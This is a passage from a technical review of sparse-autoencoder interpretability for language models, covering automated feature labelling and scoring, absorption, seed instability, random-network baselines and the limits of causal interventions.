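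O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders on embeddings of whole abstracts, with separate autoencoders for 272,000 astronomy papers and 153,000 machine learning papers. The three they studied most had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 features, of which 16, 32 and 64, respectively, could be active at once. Each feature describes an abstract as a whole, so a reader cannot see which words activated it, and those words are often the best clue to its meaning.

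They also found that, with k fixed, the error fell in proportion to n^−α, where n is the number of features and α lies between 0.12 and 0.18. Doubling the dictionary therefore cuts the error by only 8 to 12 per cent, and the curve shows no size at which the dictionary is complete. Features also *split* as dictionaries grow. A feature in a small dictionary reappears in a larger one as several narrower features, each active on a subtopic, so the level of detail at which a concept appears depends partly on the dictionary's size. Within one dictionary, O'Neill and colleagues found *families*, in which a frequently active parent feature covers the common theme of several rarer ones.

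### Writing a label and testing it

Most labelling follows the procedure that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran autoencoders over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they showed 40 excerpts of 32 tokens to Llama 3.1 70B, marking the active tokens and listing their activation strengths, and asked what the excerpts had in common. One feature was active in phrases such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". Its label describes prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or reversal. At their prices, a million labels would cost $200. Jiang and colleagues use a shorter version of this procedure.

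The choice of corpus affects which features can get a label, because a feature that seems dead on one set of texts may activate on another. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent never activated on those 10 million tokens, which Paulo and colleagues had cut into passages of 256 tokens. The share fell to 5 per cent with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, and to 1 per cent with text closer to the training data, even for short passages.

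The next step is to test whether the label predicts the feature's activity on new examples. A second language model, the scorer, receives the label and some new text. In *simulation*, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for single neurons, the scorer predicts how active the feature is on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should mainly predict whether the feature is on, because it is off almost everywhere. They proposed two tests that take less compute. In *detection*, the scorer judges whether the feature is active anywhere in an excerpt. In *fuzzing*, it sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places.

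The two tests reveal different errors. Suppose a feature responds to the word "return" only when the subject is tax, and its label is "the word 'return'". The label scores well on fuzzing because the marked tokens match it. It scores worse on detection because the scorer also predicts activity in sentences about returning home.

O'Neill and colleagues scored their labels in a similar way, by having a model rate how likely a feature was to be active on a given abstract. Across their autoencoders, the median correlation between these ratings and whether the feature was actually active was between 0.85 and 0.98 for astronomy and between 0.65 and 0.71 for machine learning. It was higher for smaller dictionaries with fewer active features, probably because their features are coarser and easier to describe. Because they tested each label on only six abstracts, the medians are informative, but not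 the scores of individual features.

Testing the labels also costs more than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that labeling 540 features cost about $5 and scoring the labels cost $45, with 100 examples per test.

A high score does not always show that the label is good. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels. The site had cut most of the active excerpts so that the strongest token was in the center, the ninth of 17. In the inactive excerpts, the ninth token was almost never marked. Chen tried a rule that ignores the label and answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked. Across 500 random features, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive excerpts, where guessing gives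 0.5) was 0.979. Language models that read the labels reached 0.838.

Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code because the site had not stored them. If the marks in the inactive excerpts had fallen at random, the rule would have scored only 0.880. But a second rule, which only counts the marks, wherever they fall, scored 0.969. The language models do not seem to have relied on the central mark, since they rarely followed it in the few excerpts where it pointed to the wrong answer. The stored scores may therefore be roughly right, but the scores alone can't show this, because the test can be passed without the label.

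One control is to repeat a test with the labels shuffled. Chen did this for simulation, using excerpts cut at random positions from ordinary web text. Over 49 features, one scorer's predictions had an average correlation with the true activity of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. This suggests that the labels carry information, although a correlation of 0.33 corresponds to only about a tenth of the variation in activity.

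### How labels fail

A label can be too narrow because the examples were too similar. Paulo and colleagues found that showing only the strongest activations gives concise labels that fit those examples but miss much of the feature's other activity. Sampling evenly from every level of activity can instead produce a label too broad to be informative. Short excerpts can also hide context that a feature depends on, since a 32-token excerpt leaves out anything said a page earlier.

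A single score can't distinguish these cases. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four, each between 0 and 1:

- *Clarity*: if a language model writes texts from the label, do they activate the feature more than random texts do?
- *Responsiveness*: among natural texts, do those that contain the described concept activate the feature more than those that don't?
- *Purity*: do the texts that activate the feature strongly all contain the concept?
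- *Faithfulness*: does changing the feature's value make the model write about the concept more often?

One example is a feature for the expression "under someone's belt", labeled "belt". A model asked for texts about belts will write about clothing, which does not activate the feature, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high because a judge who sees "under his belt" in a natural text agrees that it involves a belt. Someone who only browses the active examples would also wrongly accept the label. Another feature responds strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowers both clarity and purity.

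Puri and colleagues used the same labelling method for the neurons of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, and for the features of two autoencoders trained on that model. These are the average scores:

| What the labels describe | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Dictionary of 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Dictionary of 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

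The features of the smaller dictionary are purer than neurons, but fewer of their labels are precise enough to produce a text that activates the feature. The larger dictionary does worse on every measure. Puri and colleagues suggest that its concepts are finer, so a language model has more trouble describing them exactly. The difference in faithfulness between neurons and features is harder to interpret, because the researchers changed neuron values and feature values in different ways.

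Some features respond to several unrelated things, as do the neurons they were supposed to replace, so any short label is either incomplete or a list. Puri and colleagues accept a list if it is complete. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict when the feature is active, but a reader of a document vector still can't tell which item a high value refers to.

A label may fit a feature's strongest activations but have little to do with the weaker ones, and tests that check only whether the feature is on can miss this. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) give a scorer the label and three texts on which the feature has low, medium and high activity, and ask it to order the texts by activity. To check the method, they made 80 synthetic features and compared each correct label with one that swapped the medium and high cases. Their test scored the correct label higher for all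 80 features, while on-or-off tests, including fuzzing, did so for at most 22.

Zhang and Wang applied the test to more than 600 autoencoders. The scorer got the full order right a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Labels are therefore quite informative about strength, but a reader who takes a higher value to mean more of the named concept will often be wrong. The scorer did slightly worse on the features that contribute most to the total activation, which are the ones a reader sees most, than on the rest (61.8 against 64.1 per cent).

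Matryoshka autoencoders showed the same pattern, with 61.6 per cent for the top quarter of features and 64.5 to 66.5 for the others. These figures are close to those for several other designs, so nesting does not seem to make features much easier to label. The comparison is rough because some designs, including JumpReLU, had many more active features per token.

Zhang and Wang also found features whose labels would exaggerate the difference between them. In one autoencoder, one feature responds to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose", and the two are rarely active together. Labels based on the texts that activate them would therefore present them as two concepts. But their directions are similar, and adding either one to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its output, making the same next word more likely.

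### Labels from effects

A feature can also be labeled by the words its direction makes the model more or less likely to produce. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model favor words about war. Neither topic is a good label alone, but together they suggest war as a metaphor in business and society, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

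They tried two ways to find a feature's effect on the model's word scores. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word, and lists the words with the highest and lowest scores. The second amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random prompts, and records which words' scores change most. The first takes less compute because it needs only one matrix multiplication. In both cases, a language model then turns the list of words into a description.

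Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether a label describes a feature's effect on the model's output. They had the model write one set of texts with the feature amplified and one set with each of two random features amplified. A judge then picked the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For one group of Gemma 2 features, the judge was right 49 per cent of the time with labels based on active texts and 56 per cent with labels based on word scores. Labels based on active texts were usually better in a second test, predicting which inputs activate the feature. For Gemma 2, giving the language model both kinds of evidence improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 per cent in both tests. The word lists also helped to find inputs that activate some features that had seemed dead.

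### Agents and trained explainers

The standard procedure writes a label once and never corrects it. *SAGE* (2025) describes a system that keeps several explanations of a feature, tests each against the feature's real activity, and refines them over several rounds. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent works similarly. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model, and scores the hypothesis on seven measures. It then proposes revisions based on the weakest measures.

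One feature had the initial label "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but the agent's tests showed that its main trigger was informal French. For another feature, very different hypotheses, including one about computer code and one about medical research, did about equally well, so the agent reported that the feature had more than one meaning.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that at least one refined label ranked above the original for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. These win rates alone are weak evidence that revision helps, because the agent made up to four revisions and a win for any of them counted. If the original and four revisions were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come first 80 per cent of the time. The case of the French feature is more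 convincing evidence.

Another approach, which takes more computation, is to train a model to write labels. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) inserts a feature's direction into a language model's activations and trains the model to describe it. The model first learns to imitate existing labels from Neuronpedia, then writes several candidate labels for each new feature. Another model writes texts based on each candidate, and the candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of those texts. Training makes high-scoring labels more likely and plausible but low-scoring ones less likely. A second round repeats the process with the improved model.

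Their main measure is how often texts written from a label activate the feature. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the rate was 21 per cent for Neuronpedia's default labels, 39 per cent for labels by GPT-5, 40 per cent for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46 per cent for the trained explainer. The trained explainer scored highest on all six layers they tested, across three models, with rates from 27 to 58 per cent. Much of the improvement over the default labels thus comes from using a stronger model, and even with the best labels, about half the texts don't activate the feature.

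In one example, Neuronpedia's default label described coding syntax for web development, and a text written from it did not activate the feature. The trained explainer named the programming language Dart and several parts of its software libraries, and a text containing most of those terms produced an activity of 136, above the previous recorded maximum of 81. However, such labels may miss the feature's weaker, more ordinary uses. The training score is the highest activity a label can produce, so it favors labels that list the strongest triggers and does not measure how much else they cover. The gains on the main measure are partly expected, since training optimized something very similar. The labels also predicted the feature's effect on the model's output more accurately in five of the six layers, which is better evidence of improvement because training did not reward it.

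### The scale of the job

*Qwen-Scope*, released in May 2026, covers every layer of seven models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Each layer has two autoencoders with between 32,000 and 128,000 features each, for a total of 544 autoencoders and about 37 million features, many of which must overlap. Labelling them all would cost about $7,400 at Paulo and colleagues' price. Scoring the labels would cost about $3.1 million at the price per feature for the 540 language-specific features. Prices vary with the model and the number of examples, but producing labels in bulk is clearly much cheaper than checking them.

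He, Wang and colleagues trained a second collection of autoencoders for the Qwen3 family, this time on models trained to follow instructions, and planned to release it in the months after their paper. They measured how accurately the autoencoders rebuild activations and how much of the model's performance remains when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. They left automated labelling of the features to future work. Their title calls the features interpretable, but neither measurement tests this. Accurate rebuilding also doesn't show whether the features are the model's own units.

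A user can find a feature in an unlabelled dictionary by comparing its activity on texts with and without some property. The Qwen team also ranked features by their activity on a single faulty reply, in which a model answering in English had switched to Chinese. A feature for Chinese text stood out, and suppressing it removed the Chinese. These searches don't require labelling the whole dictionary, but someone must first know which property or fault to look for.

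## What would show that a feature reflects what a model encodes?

A language model can answer a question about a text correctly, and a label can predict when a dictionary feature is active, without either fact settling what the studied model encodes. "Encodes" can mean four different things, and each calls for its own test:

- *Decodability*: can a simple probe predict the answer to a question from the model's activations?
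- *Coverage*: how much of the variation in the activations does a set of features account for?
- *Own units*: is the model built from these features, or would other features describe its activations equally well?
- *Causal use*: does the model's output depend on the feature, by the route the model normally follows?

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, draws similar distinctions. A method has *recoverability* if it finds the underlying structure it was supposed to find. A feature has *semantic interpretability* if its description predicts when it is active or what it does. An explanation has *mechanistic faithfulness* if it identifies computations that the original model performs. *Behavioral utility* is success at a stated task. These properties can occur together, but none implies another.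 For example, a feature might predict the sentiment of a text, or help someone steer a model towards cheerful replies, and still play no part in how the model judges sentiment.

Decodability and coverage have formulas. Let x be an activation, q the yes/no answer to a question about the text, and g a probe. Then

decodability(q) = max over g of P( g(x) = q )

where P is the share of new texts, absent from the probe's training, on which the prediction is right. When most answers are no, this number is flattering, so it helps to rescale it to (accuracy − b)/(1 − b), where b is the accuracy of always giving the commoner answer. For Sun and colleagues' answer predictor, with an accuracy of 96 per cent and a b of 88 per cent, the rescaled figure is 8/12, or 0.67.

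For a list of features z,

coverage(z) = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation, E is an average over texts, and x̂ is the activation rebuilt from the features. A dictionary's decoder supplies x̂. For a list of questions, we fit the best linear reconstruction x̂ = Bz + c. Coverage is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and 0 if it is no better than guessing the average every time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, use the same formula under its usual name, explained variance.

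### Two perfect answers, less than half the variation

Suppose that a model's activations have the form

x = 3a₁u₁ + 2a₂u₂ + 4a₃u₃

where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are directions of length one at right angles to each other. Each *a* is 1 if the text has a certain trait and 0 if it does not. Let the traits be that the text mentions time, that it contains dialogue, and that it is in the first person. Half of all texts have each trait, and the traits are independent. The question list asks only about time and dialogue.

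A probe can decode both answers perfectly. The activation along u₁ is 3 when the text mentions time and 0 when it doesn't, so a cut-off at 1.5 separates the two cases. Along u₂ the values are 2 and 0, so a cut-off at 1 separates them.

An evenly split yes/no trait has a variance of 1/4, so the three terms contribute 9/4, 4/4 and 16/4 to the total variance, which is 29/4. The two answers fix the first two terms exactly. The best available guess for the third is its average, 2u₃, which leaves an error of 16/4. The coverage is therefore 1 − 16/29 = 13/29, or about 45 per cent. The list misses more than half of the variance in this model's activations, even though every answer on it is right.

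The gap can also shrink when we add a question whose answer only correlates with what the model represents. Suppose we add "Does the text contain the word 'I'?", and its answer matches the first-person trait in 90 per cent of texts, with false positives and false negatives equally likely. The correlation is then 0.8, so the new answer accounts for 64 per cent of the third term's variance, and coverage rises to 80 per cent even though the third direction does not represent the word "I".

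A dictionary with three features could rebuild these activations exactly, including the trait that nobody asked about. Its third feature would be active on every first-person text and on no others. But if the labelling model was given only examples from diaries, it might label that feature "diary entries". Coverage would still be 100 per cent, because the formula doesn't use the labels.

### Why coverage can't identify the model's own units

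Coverage depends only on the space that the features span. If we replace the answers z with mixtures of them, z′ = Rz, where R is any invertible matrix, such as a rotation, we can still get the same reconstruction. If Bz + c was the best reconstruction from the original answers, BR⁻¹z′ + c equals it for every text, because R⁻¹R cancels. The error and the coverage therefore stay the same.

In the example, we could replace a₁ and a₂ with

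m₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and m₂ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2

These also cover exactly 13/29 of the variance. But m₁ is 0 for a text with neither time nor dialogue, about 0.71 for a text with one of them, and about 1.41 for a text with both. No person would ask a question that has these values as its answers. So even if a list of questions covered 100 per cent of the variance, that would not show that the questions are the model's own units. A referee raised the same objection to the 35 questions that predict brain responses.

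One way to choose between the two pairs is by sparsity. If time and dialogue each occur in one text in ten, independently, the original pair has an average of 0.2 non-zero values per text. The rotated pair has 0.37, because any text with just one of the traits makes both mixtures non-zero. Dictionary learning favors the description with fewer active features, which here is the original pair. The original pair's relative advantage grows as the traits become rarer.

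Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, turn this preference into a theorem. They assume that a model builds every activation exactly from M features, with at most K active at once, that the features' directions do not overlap too much, and that the texts are varied enough to cover every combination of K features. Any dictionary that rebuilds the activations exactly then needs at least K active features for some texts, and at least 2K if it has fewer than M features in total. If it has M features and never more than K active at once, it must be the same as the original dictionary, except perhaps in the order of its features.

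If the assumptions hold, the model has its own units, and any exact description that is sparse enough must find them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg point out that the theorem doesn't show that the assumptions hold for any real model. Real dictionaries also reconstruct activations only approximately, and training may not reach the best solution. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether learned dictionaries do better than a list of questions.

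### What a dictionary leaves out

Korznikov and colleagues trained a dictionary on a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. It used about 160 active features per token and reached a coverage of 0.85. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.862 for GPT-2 with 32 active features and 0.902 with 80. These dictionaries miss roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance. The missing part could still matter a great deal, because variance measures how much an activation varies, not how much the model's output depends on that variation.

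The missing part also complicates experiments in which researchers edit a feature and watch the output. Take the activation (3, 4.5) from the earlier example, which a dictionary rebuilt as (3.24, 4.32). If a researcher replaces the activation with the rebuilt version, the model's output may change before anyone has edited a feature at all. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change to the original activation:

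x′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z)

Here z′ is the edited list of feature values. If z′ equals z, the activation stays at (3, 4.5). Halving the active feature's value, from 5.4 to 2.7, changes the activation to (1.38, 2.34) and leaves the original error in place.

A probe can miss this kind of damage. If researchers fit a new probe to the rebuilt activations, it may read a property as accurately as before. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that the model's own later layers, whose weights stay fixed, may still be unable to use those activations.

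A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well while its features are too active. In the worked example, where the directions are at right angles, the squared feature values add up to the squared length of the activation. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) proves that this holds approximately when the directions are nearly at right angles, and uses it as a check. A large mismatch between the two quantities means either that the features are too active or that the dictionary's directions overlap too much.

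A more serious problem is that a dictionary can have high coverage without finding the right features. Nobody knows what the right features are in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. They trained dictionaries of four designs on these activations, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active. When every direction was equally common, three designs reached a coverage of about 0.67 but found almost none of the true directions. One of the three matched 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. The fourth design, which applies the top-k rule to each activation separately, found 99.9 per cent of the true directions.

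In a second version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others, as seems true of concepts in text. All four designs now reached a coverage of about 0.71. The top-k design found 43 per cent of the directions and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

This test is harsh because its 20 active features share only 100 dimensions, which is about three times as dense as 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. One design also achieved a near-perfect result, so failure was not inevitable. But the test does show that good reconstruction does not guarantee correct features. Another synthetic experiment, which Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, suggests that results depend heavily on settings that researchers must guess for a real model. With 128 true features, a top-k dictionary found 98.4 per cent of them when it allowed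 20 active features and 23.4 per cent when it allowed 50.

### Features with missing cases

Absorption can leave a feature inactive even when the model encodes the information the feature seems to represent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to the sparsity objective. Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to reduce it.

Researchers tested an autoencoder on four artificial features, the first present 25 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent each. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. The researchers then made the second feature occur only with the first, as "dog" occurs only with "animal". The unit for the first feature now switched off whenever the second was present, and the unit for the second had a direction that combined both.

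The reason is the L1 penalty. Two separate units, each with a value of 1, add a total of 2 to the penalty. A single unit pointing halfway between their directions, which are at right angles, reconstructs the same activation with a value of √2 (about 1.41) and adds only that much. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favors the single unit. So the theorem's ideal case, in which features occur in every combination, no longer holds once one concept implies another.

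Chanin and colleagues then looked for the effect in Gemma 2 2B, using a property with a known answer, the first letter of a word. The model completed prompts such as "dog has the first letter:". In one dictionary for layer 3, feature 6510 appeared to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score was 0.81, where 1 would mean that it found every case with no false positives. Yet it was inactive on "short", a word that the model could spell and that a linear probe classified correctly. Feature 1085, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead.

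Feature 1085's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of feature 6510's. But its value on "short" was about five times as high, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Removing feature 1085 damaged the model's spelling of "short" far more than removing any other feature. When the researchers first subtracted the probe's direction from feature 1085, removing the rest of it had no significant effect.

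In this case the property was decodable, the dictionary's reconstruction included it, and the model used it. Only the feature with the obvious label failed to reflect it. Someone monitoring that feature would have concluded that the model had not encoded the S.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred dictionaries they examined, and no dictionary's best single features matched the linear probes. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more absorption. The researchers probably undercounted it, because they included only cases in which the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes over.

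More training does not obviously help. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in one series of dictionaries, a tenfold increase in the training budget slightly improved how much of the model's performance survived reconstruction, from 0.964 to 0.970, while measured absorption almost doubled, from 0.19 to 0.37.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more hopeful. They extend their theory to concepts that imply one another, and predict that a general feature lost as a dictionary grows will return once the dictionary is large enough, if the number of active features is suitable. They tested this on embeddings of whole texts, using hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species. Dictionaries with 65,000 or 131,000 features recovered the concepts best at every level of each hierarchy, and some general concepts disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones.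 This is hard to reconcile with the finding that larger dictionaries absorb more, although that finding came from single tokens and dictionaries of at most 65,000 features. Until someone runs both measurements on the same dictionaries, it is safest to treat an inactive feature as only weak evidence that the concept is absent.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If a dictionary lists a model's own units, a second dictionary trained the same way should list the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. Features have no natural order, so they paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the pairs' average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when matched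 by encoder weights and by decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

Two dictionaries of 32,000 features for a layer of Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, the share was 30 per cent. Across nine dictionaries for the smaller model, about 35 per cent of features appeared in only one. Many of these were readable. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its closest match in a second dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is useful in practice for dividing up the activations, but is not a complete list of the features a model "truly" uses.

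To measure this instability feature by feature, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, returning in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, returning in at most 5 per cent. On average, a feature returned in about 75 per cent of runs. This rate is much higher than the earlier figures, but the dictionaries were smaller, which by itself increases overlap, and the criterion was looser because it compared only decoder directions.

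Gerasimov and colleagues also compared removing random sets of stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones, to make up for the unstable features' lower activity. Removing the unstable features had only a small effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. The labels of unstable features more often described superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent of the labels of stable features.

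The unstable features seldom came back individually, but together they spanned nearly the same subspace in every run, so they were not just noise. This is the rotation argument in a real model, with different axes for nearly the same space in each run. To check that this explanation could work, Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dictionary in which 20 features shared a two-dimensional plane and 80 did not. New autoencoders found the 80 almost perfectly every time. They also found the plane, but placed different features in it on each run. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

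Stability depends on the design of the autoencoder, and greater stability came with lower coverage. With an L1 penalty and 62 active features, 81 per cent of features were stable and 0.3 per cent unstable, and coverage was 0.833, compared with 0.892 for the top-k design with 64 active features. Longer training reduced the unstable share of the top-k features only to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off after 10 billion tokens.

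Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that we should expect some variation if models do have units of their own. A dictionary with too few features must leave some out, and their theory predicts that it keeps the most common ones. By analogy, a person with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a pavement every morning might find a single word for the combination handy, but couldn't use it to mention a tree alone. The separate words are therefore worth keeping, even as the vocabulary grows.

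To test this, they trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was mostly zero and never above 15 per cent.

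These results are good evidence that dictionaries are not arbitrary. They also fit the seed experiments, in which the most frequently active features tended to be shared across seeds. But three in ten features had no match in at least one larger dictionary, and a feature that recurs can still have a misleading label. The results support the view that dictionaries contain a core of reproducible features and many others that depend on the run, so a claim about any single feature should include how consistently that feature appears across seeds.

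### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

Another check is whether the usual measures distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained autoencoders on the activations of both versions, had a language model label 100 features from each dictionary, and scored the labels with the fuzzing test.

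In many settings, the random networks' label scores and reconstruction measures were close to those of the trained networks. When the researchers ran a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, the label scores fell to about chance, which shows that not just any input produces good scores.

One likely explanation is that the structure comes from the text. Each word is rare, and a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so a dictionary can find a feature for it and a language model can easily name that feature. Heap and colleagues accept that such a dictionary may accurately describe the little that a random network does. The result shows that a dictionary can have readable labels and good reconstruction even when the model has learned nothing, but not that features from trained models are illusory. The same caution applies to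 question-specified features, since a probe may find the answer to "Does the text mention time?" in a random network if the words that reveal it can be detected in the network's activations.

Other measures do separate trained networks from random ones. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract properties, while features from random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Label scores differed more between trained and random networks for the smallest models, which agrees with what Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model. Testing reproducibility also reveals a failure that automatic labelling misses. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed experiment on a random GPT-2, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although the labels could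 still score well.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues reversed the experiment by keeping the language model intact and making part of the autoencoder random. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at their random starting values, so training could change when each feature was active but not its direction. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights. In a "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but it had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

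The soft-frozen dictionaries scored close to fully trained ones on all four of the usual measures. They scored 0.79 on coverage, compared with 0.85 for the fully trained dictionaries, and 0.87 on label accuracy, compared with 0.90. For detecting a known concept with a single feature, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. For targeted editing, such as changing which country a model places Paris in without changing which language it associates with the city, they were 0.73 and 0.72.

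How damaging this is depends on how random a soft-frozen dictionary is. A direction can turn by up to 37 degrees and still have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a direction that turns the full 37 degrees can gain a component of 0.6 along something it has learned. Because this allows a great deal of learning, the comparison is better evidence of how little precision the measures require than of what random features can do.

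The completely fixed decoder is a better test of randomness. Its coverage fell to 0.58 and its editing scores to between 0.57 and 0.62, both clearly worse than with full training. But in one comparison, it scored 0.70 at detecting concepts with a single feature, the same as the fully trained dictionary. Among tens of thousands of features, some will fit almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a verdict on autoencoders themselves.

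Later evidence supports that reading. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares trained dictionaries for image models with dictionaries of random directions. In one setting, the trained dictionaries left 10.5 per cent of the variance unexplained with 552 active features, while the random ones left 18.5 per cent unexplained with 1,177. Learned directions therefore describe the activations better with fewer features, even if other scores are nearly the same for both.

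Some of those scores also can't reliably distinguish a better dictionary from a worse one. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the standard tests five times on the same dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and calculated how large a difference between two single runs has to be before it is unlikely to be noise. For detecting a concept with one feature, the threshold was 0.035, larger than the 0.03 gap between the soft-frozen and trained dictionaries. Two other tests, which measure how precisely researchers can remove one concept and leave others alone, gave lower scores as training went on, so taken at face value, their results would make an untrained dictionary look better than a trained one. A tie on such tests is therefore weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good, and a high score is also weak evidence that either has found the model's own units.

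### From a feature to its use

Researchers need to intervene on a model to support a causal claim about a feature. This is easier with dictionary features, because each comes with a direction that researchers can add to the activation or remove from it. They would first have to fit a direction for a question feature.

A successful intervention can still mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose activations have three numbers and whose output is the sum of the second and third. Input A produces (2, 0, 1) and an output of 1. Input B produces (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. The first number distinguishes the inputs but does not affect the output. The second can affect the output but is zero for both inputs, so without an intervention, the outputs differ only because of the third.

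Suppose a researcher copies the value of a feature with direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from A into B. The activation for B becomes (1, 1, 0), and the output becomes 1, exactly as for A. The feature appears to pass a causal test, because it distinguishes the inputs and transferring it transfers the behavior. But the edit has carried information from a number that doesn't affect the output into one that is normally unused. The third number, which determines the output in the unedited model, has not changed. The researcher would have to test the direction's two components separately to expose the error.

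Removing a feature may also leave the output unchanged even though the model normally uses that feature, if the model can compute the same result by another route. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore treat a predicted change in behavior after an edit as moderate evidence of a feature's role. For stronger evidence, they ask for controls for reconstruction error, changes to the input that alter only the relevant meaning, and tests of alternative routes.

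A readable label is also weak evidence of what a feature can do. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. They scored each autoencoder on how well labels predicted its features' activity, and on steering, which was how well adding a feature's direction made the model write about the labeled concept while still following instructions fluently. The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.30, so in a random pair of autoencoders, the one with better labels was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

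They then kept only the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next word, which improved steering considerably. Among these features, the correlation between steering performance and interpretability fell to about zero.

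## Can the questions be put to a model's activations instead of its text?

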